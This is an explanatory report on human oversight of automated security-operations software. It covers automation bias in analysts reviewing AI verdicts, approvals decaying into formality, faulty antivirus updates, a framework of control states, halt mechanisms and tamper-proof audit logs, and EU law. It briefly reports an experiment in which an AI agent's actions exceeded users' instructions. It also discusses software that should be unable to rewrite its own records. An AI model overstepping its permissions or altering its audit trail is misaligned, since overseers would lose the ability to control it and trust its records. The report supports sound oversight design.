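When analysts at a security operations center (SOC) review more alerts, the SOC detects more threats if unanswered requests are treated as refusals, or has fewer wrongful shutdowns if its software acts by default.

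The model assumes that 2% of events are attacks, so 10,000 events include 200 attacks. Compared with reviewing 12% of alerts, full review misses 17 more attacks and avoids about 1,170 wrongful actions. Full review is therefore better unless missing an attack costs at least 68 times as much as a wrongful action. In the earlier cost example, this ratio was 100 for the laptop and 5 for the payment server, so the software should isolate laptops without review but not payment servers.

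Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best share to review lies between the extremes, but their formulas don't support this. Both formulas are linear in r, the share reviewed, so for any given set of costs the best choice is to review either as much as possible or nothing. A middle share could be best if analysts reviewed the most doubtful alerts instead of random ones, or if they became less accurate as their workload grew. Aljumaily and colleagues suggest adding such fatigue to the model and having analysts review the highest-priority alerts first. The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out the time alerts spend in the queue, which makes full review look better than it would be during a fast attack.

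### A limit on needless escalations

A security operations center can limit the share of escalated alerts that are benign, rather than the number of alerts that analysts receive. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) tested this on 74,909 alerts from 90 days of real operations, all with analysts' verdicts. They allowed at most 10% of the alerts that the software escalated to be benign.

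The researchers compared three methods. A reinforcement-learning policy learned from rewards which alerts to escalate. An isolation forest picked out alerts that were easy to separate from the rest, and an autoencoder picked out those that didn't resemble past benign ones. Many alerts had identical features, leaving only 503 distinct patterns, so the researchers ranked groups of matching alerts. All three methods met the limit when each selected its top 32 groups. The benign share was 0.000 for the learned policy, 0.007 for the autoencoder and 0.041 for the isolation forest.

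The methods selected largely different alerts. The isolation forest and the autoencoder used the same seven features but had none of their 32 groups in common. A SOC that relies on one method may therefore miss threats that another would have escalated. Combining the methods would cover more, but analysts would have to review the combined list, which would use up some of the capacity that the limit was meant to protect.

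The learned policy's perfect score should be treated with caution. When Ghifiardi and Rachman ranked individual alerts instead of groups, half of the policy's top 10,487 alerts were benign, compared with 4% for the isolation forest and 14% for the autoencoder. They consider the group figures more valid because ties between identical alerts distort the individual ranking. Still, the policy isn't ready to decide what analysts see, because its benign share is zero or half depending on how alerts are counted.

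The two anomaly detectors also depended on one feature, the category the SIEM had already given each alert. That category alone almost reproduced the analysts' verdicts. Without it, more than 86% of the alerts in the detectors' top 32 groups were benign. Performance fell sharply when the researchers applied the methods to another organisation's alerts without retraining.

The limit would make the workload manageable. The 74,909 alerts amount to about 35 an hour, nearly three times what the analyst in the queue model can handle. The top 10,487 amount to about five an hour, and that analyst would reach a decision on each in under nine minutes on average.

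But the limit applies only to wasted reviews, not missed threats. Analysts had labelled 37,205 of the alerts as threats, so escalating 10,487 alerts would miss at least 72% of the threats. To find out what the software misses, analysts have to review some of the alerts it didn't escalate. Reviewing five of these at random each day for 90 days would measure the share that were threats to within about five percentage points. That would be informative in this dataset, where half the alerts were threats. At the supercomputing centre, about one alert in 10,000 belonged to a successful attack, so a sample of the same size would probably contain none.

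## How well people judge what the system hands them

An analyst who is awake, qualified and in no hurry can still dismiss a real attack or approve a wrongful isolation. Seeing the software's assessment first prevents some of these mistakes and causes others.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output and to discount information that contradicts it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an error of commission, an analyst follows wrong advice, for example by isolating the payment server because the software has mistaken a backup for data theft. In an error of omission, the analyst overlooks an attack that the software didn't flag.

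Complacency is the related habit of checking an automated system less often than its mistakes justify. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in 2010. They found that complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and that both problems affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. They attributed both problems largely to people paying less attention to a system that is usually right. Paying less attention to reliable software is a sensible way to get through a long queue, but it makes analysts least likely to check the software when it makes its first mistake in months.

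### A trial with planted mistakes

An October article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), reported that analysts missed three times as many attacks when an AI had told them something was safe. The figure very probably comes from a Microsoft trial with matching numbers, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025).

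Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft. Each judged whether 25 emails, all reported as suspicious by Microsoft employees, were malicious. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the verdict of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it called malicious listed first. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI had produced it.

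The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to invent mistakes for it. Each queue included one attack labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious, both with plausible explanations.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong decisions without the agent | Wrong decisions with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Attack | Safe (planted mistake) | 17% | 46% |
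| Harmless | Safe | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted mistake) | 48% | 54% |

The "three times" figure compares 46% with 17%. Each analyst had only one such email, so about 26 of 56 analysts missed the attack with the agent and 9 of 52 missed it without the agent. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences for emails that the agent called malicious could easily be.

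The analysts deferred to "safe" verdicts but judged "malicious" ones for themselves. One possible reason is that an explanation of a malicious verdict points to something they can check, such as a link to a fake login page, whereas an explanation of a safe verdict mostly lists things the agent didn't find.

The payment scheme also rewarded deference. Bono told the analysts that 95% of the agent's "safe" verdicts were correct, and gave them four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. Accepting a "safe" verdict therefore earned 0.95 points on average, compared with 0.2 for rejecting it. Doing so without opening the email also saved time, which raised their pay. But the analysts didn't accept every "malicious" verdict, although that would have been profitable too.

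The planted mistakes were probably easier to spot than real ones, because the agent had actually recognised all these attacks. A real agent is more likely to miss emails that people also find difficult, so the unaided analysts might have missed more than 17% of them. The trial also lasted only one session and used emails rather than live alerts.

### Reviewing what the AI calls safe

Microsoft's product closes the emails that it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono supports this, arguing that analysts who reviewed them would mostly agree with the agent anyway. But in the trial they still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent supposedly missed. If the agent recognises a share s of all attacks, analysts who see its verdicts and review every email find a share

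D = 0.88s + 0.54(1 − s)

Bono designed the queues to imitate an agent that recognises 80% of attacks. With s at 0.8, the trial's figures give these results:

| Who reviews the emails that the agent calls safe | Attacks found | Harmless emails among them that the reviewer flags |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 0% |
| An analyst who sees the verdict | 81% | 14% |
| An analyst who doesn't see the verdict | 87% | 35% |

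The last row assumes that analysts who don't see the verdict do as well as the control group. They find the most attacks but also raise the most false alarms.

Review also takes time. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email. (Bono's table gives this figure in seconds, but the totals add up only if the unit is minutes.) If one in 20 "safe" emails is an attack, an analyst needs a little over an hour to catch one. That time is well spent if the attack could lead to ransomware. If only one in 2,000 is an attack, catching one takes more than 100 hours, and reviewing a random sample makes more sense.

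Analysts can also do worse with a poor agent than alone. The control group found about 82% of attacks, and D falls below that if the agent recognises fewer than about 82% of them. This break-even point is rough because it depends on the difference between 12% and 18% in the first table, which may be due to chance. In one of Canale's simulations, a language model closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of a real attack, so it recognised 47% to 64% of them. If analysts deferred to it as they did to Microsoft's agent, they would find 70% to 76% of attacks. The model also removed about 90% of the false positives, so an overloaded SOC might still be better off with it.

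Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes the underlying problem as a loss of independence. Two checks protect well if they fail in different cases. If the agent misses 20% of attacks and analysts independently miss 17%, only 3.4% get past both, but 9.2% do when the analysts see the agent's verdict first. Ghanem proposes measuring this loss by dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the machine's mistakes by the reviewer's miss rate on other cases. The ratio is 1 for independent checks and was about 2.7 in Bono's trial.

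### Experts and their own judgement

Automation bias is stronger in some settings than in others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by working fast. Evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their real job. Bono's analysts were professionals doing a familiar task, so their deference is harder to dismiss, although their pay also rewarded speed.

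People can also trust software too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. In both groups, people rejected correct advice from an AI significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. However, that experiment covered only errors of commission, while the largest effect in Bono's trial was on attacks that the agent hadn't flagged.

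In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), staff at security operations centers ranked over-reliance on AI above hallucination (a language model making up facts) as a concern. Many still wanted to adopt AI because they felt pressure from competitors.

### Loss of practice

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the parts they understand and leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. People have to take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than routine work, but they get less practice because a machine does the routine work. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned their skills by running it by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

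Another of Bainbridge's points applies to approval requests. If an organisation uses a computer because it can weigh more information more quickly than a person, the person can't check its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who oversee AI agents may eventually lose the knowledge they need to judge the agents' work. In a SOC, this could mean that an analyst who has never investigated an ordinary infected laptop gets a request to isolate the payment server. Such a loss is plausible, but a trial as short as Bono's can't measure how quickly it happens.

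*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. A SOC could hide the software's verdict on a random tenth of alerts. Analysts would get some practice judging alerts on their own, and the SOC could compare their unaided accuracy from year to year. It would have to accept slower work or more false alarms on those alerts.

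### From approving actions to reading summaries

Suppose a security operations center introduces software that requests approval before isolating a computer. At first, analysts open the logs behind every request. After fifty correct requests they read only the software's summary, and after several hundred they read the headline and press "Approve". Their manager notices that they never refuse, and replaces the requests with a daily report of what the software did. Each step is reasonable given the one before it, but together they eliminate human approval without anyone having decided to do so.

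Fatigue from the volume of requests speeds this up, and so do incentives. A SOC that rewards analysts for closing more tickets encourages them to agree with the software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends removing such targets and separating the person who approves an action from anyone who benefits from its approval. It also suggests checking whether an AI agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user gets tired.

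According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a system whose approvals are only a formality has more autonomy in practice than its settings show. The profiles call for evidence that approval works, including how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. None of these is conclusive alone. Planting wrong proposals, which are blocked before they take effect, can show whether analysts are still checking.

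*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study in which two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's security operations center (SOC) and built an AI assistant to collect evidence and draft reports. The assistant could read the SOC's systems but not change them. Other analysts, most of them students, could use it in the last four months. They reused its output in more than 90% of the cases where they used it, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time compared with their own estimates for manual work.

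Banstola and colleagues attribute the high rate of reuse mainly to how easy the drafts were to check. The assistant laid out its evidence as an analyst would, and a later version added screenshots of each page it had consulted. But the high rate doesn't show that people checked the drafts. Most alerts were harmless, so an assistant that called every alert harmless would usually have been right too.

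In the experiment *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve an AI agent's actions as it worked allowed 40% of the requests that went beyond their instructions (96 of 238).

In the first random sample, participants who wrote rules beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than those who approved actions as they came up, even though writing rules beforehand lets people think without time pressure. Only 16 people wrote rules and 34 approved each action, so the true difference could be about 10 to 40 points. Security engineers would probably write better rules than these participants did, but a SOC still needs to test its playbooks against actions they should forbid.

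### People, software and teams compared

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis, pools studies that compare people working with AI to people or AI alone. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Results varied widely between studies, so neither average predicts much about a particular security operations center.

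According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), an earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone at making decisions, but better at creating content. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better. HaCRS, whose helpers typed inputs that its software couldn't find, fits this pattern.

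Approving containment is a decision task, the less favourable kind. But comparison with the better party is a demanding test for a SOC, which often doesn't know in advance whether the analyst or the software will do better on a given alert. For example, an analyst who knows that testers are in the building may do much better than the software, but only on that day.

Three experiments are closer to security operations. The first, reported in *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023), tested a prototype defence agent in Estonia in 2022. Six teams defended simulated military power grids while attacking one another. Three of them, chosen at random, had the agent, which mapped the network and the attacks and advised the team on what to do next.

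According to Argonne National Laboratory, which developed the agent, all six teams kept their grids online, so that outcome can't show whether the agent helped. With only six teams, the three that had the agent would also have a 1 in 20 chance of taking the top three places even if it made no difference.

Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) ran the second experiment, reported in *Bounded Reasoning*, as an online game with 80 Mechanical Turk workers from software and IT. In each of 40 rounds, players chose one of six weak points in a cloud system to protect, while an automated attacker chose one to attack. Two automated defenders played the same game. They did better than people in rounds 11 to 20, and people did better in the last ten, when the attacker acted least at random. Both gaps were small. The attacker could break into at most one place per round, so even poor players kept most of the data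 safe. Aref and colleagues treat the comparison between people and software as descriptive only.

A clearer result is that people seldom protected the same place again after a failed defence. They did so only 8% to 13% of the time, less than the 17% expected from random choice. After a successful defence they did so 27% to 36% of the time, depending on the version of the game. An attacker who noticed this could return to the place where they had just succeeded. The automated defenders showed no such pattern.

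The third comparison comes from *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a 2025 hacking contest. Teams had ten days to solve 16 security puzzles with the help of language models.

| Approach | Teams | Puzzles solved on average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People directed a language model and ran the tools | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| AI agent worked alone | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
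| Hybrid | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The ranking favours combining people with agents, but the teams chose their own approach, and a team that can build an AI agent probably knows more about security and programming than one that can't. The table also leaves out the 16 participating teams without a valid solution. The most suggestive result is that the two fully automated teams solved none of the three puzzles that required taking apart a compiled program, while at least one hybrid team solved each of them. That fits the idea that people help when an agent gets stuck, though it could just as well reflect three strong teams.

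### What an approval request should show

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how the makers of AI agents are moving beyond a simple choice between approving and refusing. The agent pauses before an action with serious consequences, presents structured information and continues only after an explicit decision, which the system records. It can also state its uncertainty and mark actions that nobody can undo. For the accounts department's laptop, a request might contain:

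| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Isolate one laptop but keep it connected to the SOC's tools |
| Evidence | Mimikatz ran at 22:58, and the employee's login then opened two file servers for the first time (with links to the original records) |
| Uncertainty | No booking for security testers found; no records from one file server since 22:30 |
| Consequences | If isolated, the employee can't use the laptop; if not, the attacker may reach more servers |
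| Reversal | Any analyst can reconnect it in about two minutes |
| No answer | The software isolates the laptop at 23:10 |

Missing server records matter as much as the evidence. Antipov points out that an AI can't conclude that a suspicious program contacted nobody if the network log never arrived. A report of only "no signs of attack" doesn't show whether the search found nothing or couldn't be carried out. Antipov also wants the software to have information on what a machine is for, who is responsible for it and what stopping it would interrupt, which it needs to fill in the consequences.

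Analysts should be able to change a proposed action as well as accept or refuse it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, one of the platforms in the Singapore Consensus, has a simple confirmation and a separate option that lets a person change the details first. With the second option, an analyst could block only a payment server's outgoing connections instead of isolating the server.

Summaries need protection because attackers may try to produce harmless-looking ones that reviewers will accept. Links to the original records help only if an analyst opens them and the attacker can't edit the records.

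Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can make people rely on AI more than they should, but reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. In the game by Aref and colleagues, half the participants saw forecasts of the attacker's moves. They typically finished faster, but there was no reliable sign that they protected more data, so extra information on the screen doesn't necessarily help. However, participants had picked which version to play, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

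Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. For an approval request, the software would show the evidence, ask the analyst for a verdict and only then reveal its own. This would probably add little time. In Bono's study, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts took about 50 minutes for the 25 emails and the control group, which didn't see them, took 57, a difference that chance could explain. The method best suits slow decisions with serious consequences. For a fast attack on a laptop, the software can isolate the machine first and then ask for an independent verdict on whether to reconnect it.

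A security operations centre (SOC) can check whether showing analysts the system's verdict helps by comparing their judgements before and after they see it. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports an experiment with four styles of explanation, in which software recorded each time a participant changed their first judgement after reading one. A SOC that records such changes and later learns which alerts were real can count how often analysts changed a wrong answer to a right one and how often they did the opposite.

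The evidence for displaying uncertainty is weaker. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) compared three displays using simulated analysts. It treated a missed attack as ten times as harmful as a false alarm, which makes an alert worth escalating if the chance of an attack is above about 9%. The simulated analyst escalated every alert above 9% with the recommended display, but only those above 70% with a misleading one. Using the lower threshold greatly reduced the harm from errors, but it would do so whatever was on the screen. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with human participants that would test whether people follow the recommendation.

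Their display also labels an alert "highly uncertain" when its probability of being an attack is between 45% and 55%. With a threshold of 9%, such an alert should clearly be escalated. The difficult alerts are those near 9%, where a little more evidence could change the decision, but this display would label them as having low uncertainty.

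## Undoing, stopping and auditing automated actions

Software that acts without approval will sometimes act wrongly. People then have to undo the action, stop the software from repeating it and find out why it happened. This is harder if the action has disabled the tools they need.

### McAfee's faulty update

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that wrongly identified svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, as a virus. According to The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010), McAfee's software quarantined the file, and the affected computers restarted repeatedly.

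McAfee released the update at 6 a.m. Pacific time, according to a company statement in Krebs on Security (2010). Within five hours the company had withdrawn it from the servers its corporate customers use. This kept the update from spreading further, but computers that already had it stayed broken.

Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, explains why the repair was slow. Many companies used a central McAfee tool to send updates to all their computers, so the faulty one spread quickly. The same tool couldn't send the correction, because the broken computers had lost their network connections. Staff generally had to go to each computer, start it in a minimal version of Windows, copy in the correction and replace the missing file. One administrator repaired some computers remotely, but only those that still had the file.

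McAfee said that the update affected 0.5% of its corporate customers, according to eWEEK's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*. But it hit many computers at once at the companies it did affect. One of Bruneau's readers reported that it disabled the computers of almost all of 600 users.

Quarantine is normally easy to reverse. Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* describes how to restore the file once the correction is in place. A rehearsal with a harmless test file would probably have gone well, because quarantining that file would not have disconnected the computer from the network. A useful rollback test also has to cover actions that cut off access to the tool needed to reverse them.

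Two precautions might have limited the damage. One is to install every update on a small test group first, as another of Bruneau's readers did. The other is a setting like Defender's that requires approval for core folders, since svchost.exe is in a Windows system folder. This setting would have helped only if the software didn't also block the file while waiting for approval.

### Why the CrowdStrike outage was different

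On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's EDR software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update contained data that the software couldn't handle, which crashed both the software and Windows itself. As in 2010, staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

The outage shows how much damage security software can do when it runs deep inside so many computers. But the software hadn't misclassified anything as an attack or tried to contain it, so analysts had no proposed action to refuse. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a framework for governing automated defence, cites the outage as an example of security software disrupting services, and explicitly not as a mistaken containment. Sending updates to a few computers first guards against both kinds of failure, while approval gates help only with mistaken containments like McAfee's.

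### Reversible actions with permanent effects

During the McAfee incident, several emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without traumatic injuries, according to *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* (Prince, 2010). Staff could restore the missing file the next day, but doing so couldn't give those patients the care they had missed.

| Action | What people can restore | What they can't |
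|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | Its connection | Work that the employee missed |
| Isolate a trading firm's server | Its connection | The trading hours lost |
| Block an emergency service's phone traffic | The line | A call that nobody received |
| Quarantine a system file | The file, if someone can reach the computer | Whatever people needed the computer for in the meantime |
| Wipe a disk | Anything in the backup | Anything newer than the backup |

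Only the last action is technically irreversible. The permanent harm from the others depends on how long the disruption lasts. Taking a laptop offline for two minutes does almost no harm, but two minutes could be too long for an emergency line. Calling an action reversible therefore makes little sense without a time limit, which the people who run the affected service should set.

### The boundaries in SecODD

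Makers of self-driving cars define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as on motorways in dry weather. Kang and colleagues define one for automated containment. It consists of permitted combinations of assets (A), times (T), levels of data sensitivity (D) and responses (P):

ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

A company with five kinds of asset, four kinds of period, three levels of sensitivity and six responses has 360 combinations, and it can permit any of these and forbid the rest. Kang and colleagues give this example for a company's SOC:

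| | Software may act alone | Software may not act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Computers outside live services, test accounts | Live administrative roles, customer-facing services |
| Time | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases, change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal or low-sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Response | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one computer | Revoke everyone's credentials, change policy across several customers |

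Under these rules, the software might not be able to isolate the accounts department's laptop on Saturday night. The laptop probably holds salary records, so the company would need to have given explicit permission beforehand. An unsupervised night would also have to count as an approved quiet period. The data rule limits interference with sensitive data, but an attacker left alone on that laptop can steal that data. A SOC that adopts the example should decide in advance which sensitive computers the software may isolate anyway.

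Kang and colleagues also allow exceptions. The rules may temporarily let the system isolate a live server if there are signs of severe ransomware and a recent check has confirmed that the software involved is trustworthy. This is sensible in a real attack, but the mistaken evidence behind a false positive could also trigger the exception.

### Four control states

At any moment the software is in one of four states:

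| State | What the software may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s₀, advisory | Propose an action for a person to approve | A playbook waits for an analyst |
| s₁, reversible | Act alone if rollback fits within a set time | Quarantine a computer for a few minutes |
| s₂, high-impact | Act alone with advance permission, followed by a compulsory review | Freeze the account that an important service uses |
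| s₃, halt | Almost nothing | People have suspended the software |

Alarms, overrides and failed updates can move the software from one state to another. A person is in the loop in s₀ and can be on the loop in s₁ and s₂.

The name of s₂ is somewhat misleading, because Kang and colleagues also require two people to approve any high-impact action that affects identities, customer-facing systems or policy across several customers. A SOC with one analyst on duty at night couldn't take such an action until a second person was available to approve it.

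### Measuring whether anyone can intervene

Kang and colleagues define the intervention probability as

P_int(s, t) = the probability that a qualified person overrides the software within a time limit, given its state s and the time t

A SOC can estimate the intervention probability from records of acknowledgements, tests of the override controls and confirmations from on-call staff. Suppose the limit is 15 minutes, an analyst on duty takes five minutes on average to intervene, and the override control works 98% of the time. If response times follow the same distribution as in the earlier timeout example, the analyst responds within the limit 95% of the time. The intervention probability is then 93% on Tuesday afternoon and 19% on a Saturday night with a 20% chance that anyone is on duty.

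A related measure is override latency, the delay before a person's override. To pass SecODD's test, the 95th percentile of this delay must be within the limit. The result depends on how the SOC counts silence. Suppose it holds 100 drills. Analysts respond to all 80 of the daytime drills, 76 of them within 15 minutes, and nobody responds to the 20 at night. Among the drills that got a response, 95% were in time, so the SOC passes. Among all 100, only 76% were in time, so it fails. Unanswered drills have to count as failures, or the test will miss the nights when nobody is there. (SecODD also has an "override viability score", but Kang and colleagues give no formula for it.)

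Recovery completion time runs from the start of a rollback until the system is back in a safe state. It excludes the time before anyone notices the mistake, so a payment server that stays offline all night and takes ten minutes to reconnect in the morning has a recovery time of ten minutes.

### Conditions for acting alone

SecODD has seven conditions for showing that an organisation took due care:

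- written boundaries, with a version number and a list of forbidden actions
- advance permission for high-impact actions, and human review within the override limit
- independent testing, including simulated attacks and a trial in which the software takes no action
- logs that reveal tampering
- safety updates installed by the vendor's deadline
- regular rehearsals of rollback, and of overrides through more than one channel
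- incident reports to an official registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

Kang and colleagues apply all seven to high-impact actions and a shorter set of controls to reversible ones. Their most useful rule is that if a rollback fails or exceeds its time limit in rehearsal, the software loses permission to act alone until it passes a new test. This gives managers a reason to keep rehearsing, since any change to the network can break an untested rollback procedure.

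### A migration mistaken for ransomware

In SecODD's main scenario, a company's approved bulk file move renames many files on an important application server. The software detects the renaming, which ransomware often does as it encrypts files. It isolates the server, ends its users' sessions and freezes the account that the server uses to log in to other systems. The isolation disrupts a service for the company's customers.

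An investigator then works through five steps:

1. *Which state was the software in?* Kang and colleagues put it in s₁, reversible automation.
2. *Was the action within the boundaries?* No. The declared boundaries didn't cover the migration, and the software had no information about it.
3. *What do the records show about each organisation's part?* The company hadn't passed its migration schedule to the software, and the supplier hadn't tested well enough how the software reacts when its data changes.
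4. *Did the company meet the conditions for due care?* The records were complete, a person could have overridden the action in time, and the rollback worked. The company still loses the benefit of those conditions for this playbook until it fixes the problem.
5. *What should change?* If information about planned changes is missing, the software should only propose actions. It should need two independent signs of ransomware before it contains anything, and should lose its permission after repeated false positives on the same kind of important system.

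The software passed three of the four checks and still disrupted the service. Good records and a working rollback shorten an outage and help explain it, but they don't prevent it. The main problem was the missing schedule, and this kind of problem is typical. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) describes defence agents trained by trial and error as quick at choosing containment actions but weak at reasoning about context.

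Each remedy has a drawback. Two signs of ransomware may not be independent, since a migration could trigger both a detector that counts renamed files and one that counts altered files. Asking for approval whenever the schedule is missing gives an attacker a reason to break the link to the schedule on a Saturday night, when nobody will answer the request. A narrow, temporary block may then be safer than waiting for approval.

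The classification is also doubtful, because Kang and colleagues themselves give freezing a service's account as an example of a high-impact action. If the action belonged in s₂, two people would have had to approve it, and the scenario would also have failed the check on human involvement.

A second scenario resembles the Entra ID lockouts of 2025. After maintenance, a clock runs slightly wrong, so employees' time-based login codes stop working. The software mistakes the failed logins for an attack and revokes everyone's credentials. This fails the human check because the software asked for human help only after it had acted. Kang and colleagues would bar the software from revoking everyone's credentials and have it slow down logins or ask users for further proof of identity instead.

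Kang and colleagues tested SecODD only on these two scenarios, not in a working SOC. They invented the scenarios, assigned the passes and failures themselves, and call the results illustrative. Both scenarios involve false positives. A scenario with a real attack would have shown how often the restrictions delay necessary containment, the main drawback of a framework like this.

### Stopping the software

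McAfee's withdrawal of its update prevented new damage but did not repair existing damage. A SOC needs to plan separately for halting an automated system and for undoing its actions. When analysts halt a containment system that appears to have wrongly isolated 40 computers, those computers stay isolated until somebody reconnects them. Reconnecting them all at once would be quick, but it would let an attacker back in if one of the 40 alerts was real. A list of every active isolation, with the evidence for each, would let analysts start with the computers that people need most.

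Kang and colleagues require at least two independent ways to halt the software. In the credentials scenario, for example, the analysts might be locked out of their own console, so the second way could be an emergency account that the software cannot disable.

Attackers can also use a stop button to switch off a defence. Kang and colleagues say that a halt must reduce the software's powers without opening new routes for attack, and that the system must log every use. Alerting several people would also be sensible. If only one playbook is causing problems, analysts can suspend it and keep the rest running, so a small mistake doesn't leave the whole network undefended.

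### Records of what the software did

SecODD's records include the alert, the surrounding information, the software's confidence, the actions it considered, the commands it ran and any human override. They also include the versions of the model, policy and playbook. Without these, an investigator might test the current software, find that it handles the migration correctly and never learn that last month's version didn't.

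The software must not be able to rewrite its audit records, even if an attacker takes control of it. One method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the match with every later one. For high-impact systems, Kang and colleagues recommend a one-way connection that lets the software send records to storage but not reach them afterwards.

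One proposed measure of evidence completeness is the share of required records available after an incident, with a suggested pass mark of 95%. A company with 19 of 20 required records would pass even if the missing one was the list of commands the software ran. It would be better to make a few records compulsory for a pass and apply the percentage to the rest.

The record should also distinguish an analyst's refusal from a failure to respond more clearly than LimaCharlie's sample playbook does, so that nobody blames an analyst for a refusal they never made.

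### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal duty of human oversight, but it covers only AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The official text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to understand its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse what it does. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. These are powers to intervene, so a system with a human on the loop could comply without an approval gate for every action. It is harder to see how a system could comply at night if nobody can use those powers then.

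Most security tools probably fall outside Article 14, which covers high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk by serving as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. The Act's introduction says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft European Commission guidelines, adds that the operator must also be a designated "critical entity". Software that isolates laptops at an ordinary company meets neither condition.

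The draft guidelines list AI that monitors a grid's networks for attacks as an example of a system that isn't high-risk. But the system the European Commission describes only alerts security staff, and it runs separately from the equipment that controls the physical grid. A tool that can disconnect the grid's controllers by itself is different, because a false positive could cut off the power.

A 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, makes such a tool harder to classify because it counts an AI system as a safety component if the system's failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* likewise points out that the consequences of a malfunction can be enough, whatever the system's stated purpose. The operator could cite the cybersecurity exemption, while a regulator could cite the danger. The Commission's guidelines can't settle this because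 they are a draft and wouldn't bind the courts even when final. AI built into regulated products, such as trains and aircraft, can also be high-risk by a separate route.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The same amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The delay isn't a good reason for operators of power grids or water supplies to wait, because a containment system bought now may still be running at the end of 2027 and may well have changed by then.

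### Who answers when nobody was on duty

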